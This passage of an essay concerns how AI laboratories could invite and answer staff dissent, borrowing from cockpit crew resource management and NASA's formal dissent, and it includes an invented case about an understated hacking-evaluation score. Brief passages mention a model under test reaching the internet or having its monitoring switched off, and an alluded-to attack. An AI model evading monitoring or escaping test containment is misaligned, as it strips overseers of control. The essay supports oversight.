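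The item in the last row of the table is the easiest to change. A laboratory could hold a mock release review with a flaw planted in the results, then see whether anyone raises it and how the person in charge responds. This would cost far less than a flight simulator, and staff would practise with the colleagues they would have to challenge in a real review.

### Who may take the controls?

The norms of inviting concerns, stating them and giving reasons for rejecting them require only someone with a doubt and someone who decides. A funder choosing between research agendas can ask an applicant, "Which of my assumptions would you drop?" These norms may matter more where judgements are hard to check. A captain whose first officer keeps quiet still has his instruments, but a research director has little to go on except what people think, so he loses more when someone keeps an opinion back.

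Taking control works in a cockpit because both pilots can see the speed, a mistaken go-around uses only some fuel and a few minutes, and only one other person can do it. The same rule would fail in a laboratory simply because so many people could use it. Suppose any of the 200 staff working on a release could halt it, and each had a 1 per cent chance of wrongly believing that the model was too dangerous. If their errors were independent, the chance that somebody would halt a safe release would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single first officer with the same error rate. In practice the staff's errors would overlap, which would lower the figure, but a laboratory that gave everyone this power would soon withdraw it.

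Strategic disagreements also have no neutral option like aborting a landing and trying again. An employee who thinks her company should leave the AI race can't test that belief during an argument, and colleagues who think a careless rival would take its place see stopping as the dangerous choice.

Some hazards in AI do resemble an unstable approach. Two people can check together whether a model under test has reached the internet or whether its monitoring is switched off. Stopping the test wastes some computing time, but staff can restart it. A laboratory could therefore name these signs beforehand and let anyone on duty stop a test when one appears. This rule would have helped in the Hugging Face attack only if somebody had been watching, and two employees had warned that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate.

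For most other decisions, the closest an employee can come to taking the controls is to refuse the work or resign. Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that staff who object loudly, and sometimes quit, have achieved a lot for the effort involved. Companies fear that their employees will decide they are working for the bad guys, which would make it harder to hire and keep staff. This fear gives a well-known engineer some power, but it gives much less to a junior employee whom the company can easily replace.

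### A constructed case: two days before a release

In this invented case, a laboratory plans to release a model on Thursday. Its safety framework requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 per cent of 200 hacking tasks. This model completed 12, or 6 per cent. On Tuesday morning Ana, a junior researcher, notices that a time limit cut the model off in 70 of the tasks while it was still working. She reruns ten of them with a longer limit, and the model completes five.

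If the model would complete half of the 70, its true score is 47 out of 200, or 23.5 per cent, which is over the line. It would reach the line by completing 28 of the 70, or 40 per cent. But ten reruns are a small sample, and the share it can complete could plausibly be between about 19 and 81 per cent. Rerunning all 70 would take a day and a half.

**Briefing.** Two weeks earlier, the manager in charge of the release should have met the people who ran the tests, told them that the limit was 20 per cent and who would decide, and asked each of them what could make the score wrong. He should also have promised to delay the release by up to three days if anyone found a flaw that could push the score over the limit. Somebody might then have mentioned the time limit, which would have prevented the problem. But the chief executive may have set the date, in which case the manager had no authority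 to promise a delay, and Ana will discover this on Tuesday. The briefing may also have been a call with 200 people, where nobody junior spoke.

**Scripted concern.** The five-part statement suits Ana's problem well:

"I'm worried about the hacking score. The time limit cut off 70 of the 200 tasks. I reran ten with more time and the model finished five, which would put us over 20 per cent. I'd like to rerun the rest by Thursday. Will you hold the release until we have the result?"

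Ana could instead write in a busy channel, "Some of these logs look a bit short, is that expected?" A colleague correctly replies that it's just the time limit, and the discussion ends. She might also say nothing because she assumes that the senior researcher who designed the test chose the limit for a good reason. A more likely failure is that she never opens the logs. A script for speaking up wouldn't help her then, just as it didn't help the Alberta students who had learned one but didn't see the dirty gloves.

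**Required answer.** The manager has to reply in writing by Wednesday morning. He may refuse if he gives a reason and says what would change his mind: "You think the time limit hid some successes. I doubt it, because most of those runs were going in circles. Rerun thirty at random, and if twelve succeed I'll hold." Twelve out of thirty is 40 per cent, the rerun success rate at which the score reaches the line. If the model can complete half of the tasks, thirty reruns will produce at least twelve successes about nine times in ten.

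The manager could also answer that the date can't move, as OpenAI's executives reportedly did. Or he could write "Thanks, looking into it" and do nothing before the model's release on Thursday. The rule therefore has to set out what happens if he doesn't answer. In a cockpit, the junior pilot takes control after two unanswered challenges. Here, two unanswered challenges could suspend the release until somebody gives a proper answer. The manager would still make the decision, but he couldn't get his way by ignoring the challenges. Somebody else has to enforce this, such as the person who carries out the release.

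**Escalation.** If Ana thinks the refusal is unreasonable, she takes it to a named senior person who isn't responsible for the date and who sees both her reason and the manager's. This fails if everyone above the manager wants the release on Thursday. It can also fail if the senior person has one day to judge a technical dispute and trusts the manager, whom he has known for years. Ana might be tempted to ask a friend at an outside testing group for a second opinion, which could get her dismissed for sharing confidential information.

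Ana may also be wrong. If the full rerun shows that the model completes only 14 of the 70, its score is 26 out of 200, or 13 per cent, and the company will have delayed a safe release. If her colleagues tease her about it for a year, the next researcher who has doubts after ten reruns will keep quiet.

### Reporting without punishment

Airlines faced the same problem with people who admit mistakes. Under reporting schemes such as the one at American Airlines, a pilot who reports an error or near miss is not punished unless the violation was wilful. NASA runs a national scheme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which removes names from reports before sharing them.

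The thousands of reports to American Airlines are evidence that pilots use these schemes, but not that the schemes prevent crashes. They also don't show how often errors happen, because reporting is voluntary and, as Helmreich and colleagues point out, nobody knows how many events go unreported. A rise in reports could mean that pilots are making more errors or that they trust the scheme more.

A laboratory could copy this fairly directly for its own near misses. An engineer might report that he turned off a monitor to finish a test and forgot to turn it back on. Nobody else may notice, so the company might learn of it only if he feels safe telling someone. But reporting covers errors and events, so it would not have helped Ana challenge a decision her manager was making that week.

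### NASA's formal dissent

NASA has a procedure for challenging decisions, which it developed after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. A team of engineers assessed the damage and, despite great uncertainty, reported "no safety of flight issue". Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A presentation on NASA's technical reports server describes how Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, kept worrying that a tyre might overheat and explode. He tried more than once to get pictures of the damage. He and a colleague who was an expert on the tyres also raised their worry in emails, but so equivocally that they confused the recipients.

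The later procedure lets someone who disagrees with a decision have the disagreement recorded and sent to the next level of management, which must resolve it. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that the disagreement have a sound rationale, that the person judge it important enough for higher managers to review, and that they ask for the procedure by name. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a dissenting opinion is "a big deal", and thinking that another solution would be better is not enough. NASA renamed the procedure "Formal Dissent" in 2020 (NASA, 2020).

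The evidence that people use the procedure comes from NASA itself, which mentions "numerous examples" of dissents that led to changes. It doesn't say how many dissents managers rejected, so the success rate is unknown. People also don't always trust the channels they are given. *NASA Disputes Claims of Lowered Risk Standards for Shuttle* reports that, before the first shuttle flight after the accident, engineers sent internal documents to a newspaper instead of using NASA's channels. Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, said he was disheartened that they had feared retribution. In *Dissenting Opinions*, NASA now tells managers to seek out dissent, which puts part of the duty on managers, who have less to fear.

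Rocha would have struggled to meet these conditions. He didn't have a sound rationale for saying that the shuttle would be lost, because the evidence he needed was in pictures he couldn't get. Ana is in a similar position on Tuesday, when ten reruns have made her suspicious and she needs time to do more. An AI safety organisation that copies formal dissent should therefore add a lower step, at which a manager who hears a specific doubt must order a check or explain why he won't. In the case above, that check is the rerun of thirty tasks. Ana would use formal dissent if she disagreed with what the manager decided afterwards.

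### The laboratories' own channels

AI companies have internal channels for raising concerns, but outsiders know little about how well they work. OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy after the scandal over its non-disparagement agreements. In 2025 *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal by campaigners, described OpenAI as the only major laboratory to have published such a policy, and reported that insiders were often poorly informed about their own company's arrangements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised OpenAI's policy as vague about protections for whistleblowers. OpenAI's channels also ran through its legal team, which would have to defend the company if a complaint led to a lawsuit.

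The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), based on a survey of the laboratories, describes a stronger arrangement in which the people who receive reports can investigate senior managers on their own initiative and hire outside experts without asking permission. The survey also asks whether a policy covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule has been broken. This matters for someone like Ana, because a badly chosen time limit may not violate any rule.

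Most outside assessments look only at what a company has written down. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that supports insiders, rates how transparent companies are about their reporting systems, and says the ratings don't cover whether those systems work. A company could therefore earn a good rating even if nobody answers its reports. Even transparency has met resistance. The Information reports that one unnamed company sent the group a cease-and-desist letter when it campaigned for publication. Companies could help outsiders judge the channels by publishing three figures each year: how many concerns staff raised, how many led to a change, and how long the answers took. According to the campaigners' 2025 appeal, no major AI company published any data on outcomes.

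The best public evidence on how safe staff feel speaking up comes from a dispute over OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, at the start of October 2026. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives both sides. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. The researchers denied leaking anything and said they had never received a written explanation of what they were accused of mishandling.

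They had spoken up inside the company. Balesni had discussed a proposal to keep AI reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive, and OpenAI's research leaders said they agreed that an industry-wide commitment was needed. The dispute was over contact with outsiders, mainly Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's objections included self-deleting messages on Signal, which Korbak called a normal security precaution.

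Wang's case bears on non-punitive reporting. She says she opened an executive's email by mistake, through access she had asked the company to remove nearly a year earlier, and reported it immediately. She also says OpenAI's stated reason for firing her was that she had repeatedly accessed the executive's email, but its spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish, but a colleague who has heard only Wang's account will hesitate to report his own mistakes. In the formula for speaking up, the firings raise c for everyone who remains, whatever the true reason for them. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to raise safety concerns, though he is not a neutral witness.

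*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, 2026) points out that the firings came two days after OpenAI's president signed a White House accord committing companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, and concludes that self-policing has failed. The case is weak support for that conclusion because its facts are in dispute, and Koch and Scorah support whistleblowers for a living. A more modest lesson is that staff who work with outside evaluators need a written rule on what they may tell them. Anthropic has one for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems and whose staff now have "employee-like access" to the company. Anthropic's employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, such as the design of Anthropic's models. A list like that lets honest employees know in advance whether a conversation will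 get them fired.

### What the law protects

Whistleblower law mainly helps after the ordinary channels have failed. It reduces the harm to someone who reports a danger to the authorities, but it doesn't make her manager more likely to listen to her in everyday work.

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, a law on the most advanced AI models, goes furthest so far. It requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains that an employee with reasonable cause may also go to the state attorney general, federal authorities or someone at the company with authority over her. Employers must remind staff of these rights in writing every year. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, staff may report that a large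 developer has made materially false statements about its safety framework or is not following it. For catastrophic risks, the law explicitly protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents.

Ana tests models for danger, so she is probably in that group. If the laboratory releases a model that scores over 20 per cent without the extra safeguards, she can report that it broke its own framework. On Tuesday she has only ten reruns, which may not amount to reasonable cause. For reports of danger that don't involve a broken rule, the law requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). If Ana were a contractor she might have no protection, because the legislature removed contractors from these provisions, according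 to a California Assembly analysis. Whoever receives her report must also be able to understand it. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert for this reason.

No federal law specifically protects AI staff. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect staff who report a "substantial and specific" danger to national security or public health or safety, even if no law is broken. Sayidali and colleagues consider this the strongest proposal, because many of the risks that worry AI staff are still legal. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent in late September and that it was still pending on 5 November.

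Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also filed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, but MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported in November that the Senate had not begun debating it. A federal law could also weaken state whistleblower protections. Anthropic supported SB 53, but Wiblin reports that it has since circulated a draft federal bill that would override most of the main state AI laws, including California's. It is unclear whether the whistleblower provisions would survive.

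Since August 2026, Article 87 of the EU AI Act has extended the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act, according to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk. The article probably doesn't cover reports of dangers that don't breach the Act.

### "Researchers argue all day already"

Staff at an AI laboratory may not need lessons in disagreement. Balesni, for example, used an internal channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist to share a link to Greenblatt's proposal that companies avoid a whole class of model designs. People who do that don't need a course in assertiveness, and the hospital trials suggest that a short one would have little effect on them anyway.

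But arguing about ideas is easier than objecting to a decision. A researcher who criticises the statistics in a colleague's paper risks some awkwardness, whereas one who says that a release should wait is opposing a date that other people's bonuses may depend on. A field can also argue constantly about technical details while nearly everyone borrows the same strategy, which is Benson-Tilsen's complaint about AI safety. The objection also doesn't apply to the duty to answer. The two OpenAI employees who warned about monitoring spoke up without any training, and the answer they received was about the schedule.

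### "Formal channels will replace frank talk"

Once there is a form for concerns, a manager can tell a worried employee to fill it in, and the employee may decide that the worry isn't worth a form. NASA's insistence that formal dissent is a serious matter could discourage people from raising smaller doubts in the same way. Companies that face lawsuits have a further reason to prefer that nobody writes a worry down. Helmreich and colleagues had a similar concern about turning CRM into procedures.

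No study seems to have measured whether formal channels reduce frank talk. The risk should be smaller if the first step is a conversation and the written record begins only when the manager refuses. In the constructed case, Ana could speak to her manager on Tuesday afternoon, and if he agreed to the rerun she would have nothing to file. An organisation can also check for the problem by asking staff each year whether they raised a concern informally and what came of it. A rise in forms alongside a fall in these conversations would suggest that the formal channel is reducing frank talk.

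If staff have no formal route they trust, they may also go straight to reporters. In November 2026 Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI thought unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that hurt the company. The report doesn't show whether the staff had told their managers first, so we can't tell from it whether internal channels had failed them.

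### "Then appoint a devil's advocate"

Some organisations assign a person to argue against each plan. This protects juniors who dissent, since nobody can resent an objection that the leader ordered. But an assigned objection is weaker evidence of a flaw than a sincere one. Suppose a release plan has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and a sincere reviewer would object 60 per cent of the time if the flaw were there and 10 per cent if it were not. If she objects, the chance of a flaw rises to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.09), or 40 per cent. An assigned critic objects whether or not there is a flaw, so the fact that he has objected leaves the chance at 10 per cent.

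An assigned critic may make good arguments even if he doesn't believe them. If he spends a day trying to break the hacking test, he might find the time limit that Ana found by luck, whether or not he believes in the task. Assigned criticism therefore suits problems that somebody can check, such as errors in an evaluation. On questions of strategy, which no check can settle, colleagues can discount his arguments as part of the role. The leader may even become more confident after hearing the other side from someone who didn't believe it.

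Leaders who want sincere dissent have to find the people who already disagree. Before a release meeting, each reviewer could anonymously write down how likely she thinks a serious flaw is, and the leader could read out the answers before giving his own. If nine reviewers say 5 per cent and one says 50, he can ask for the reasoning behind the 50, and that reviewer can decide whether to identify herself.
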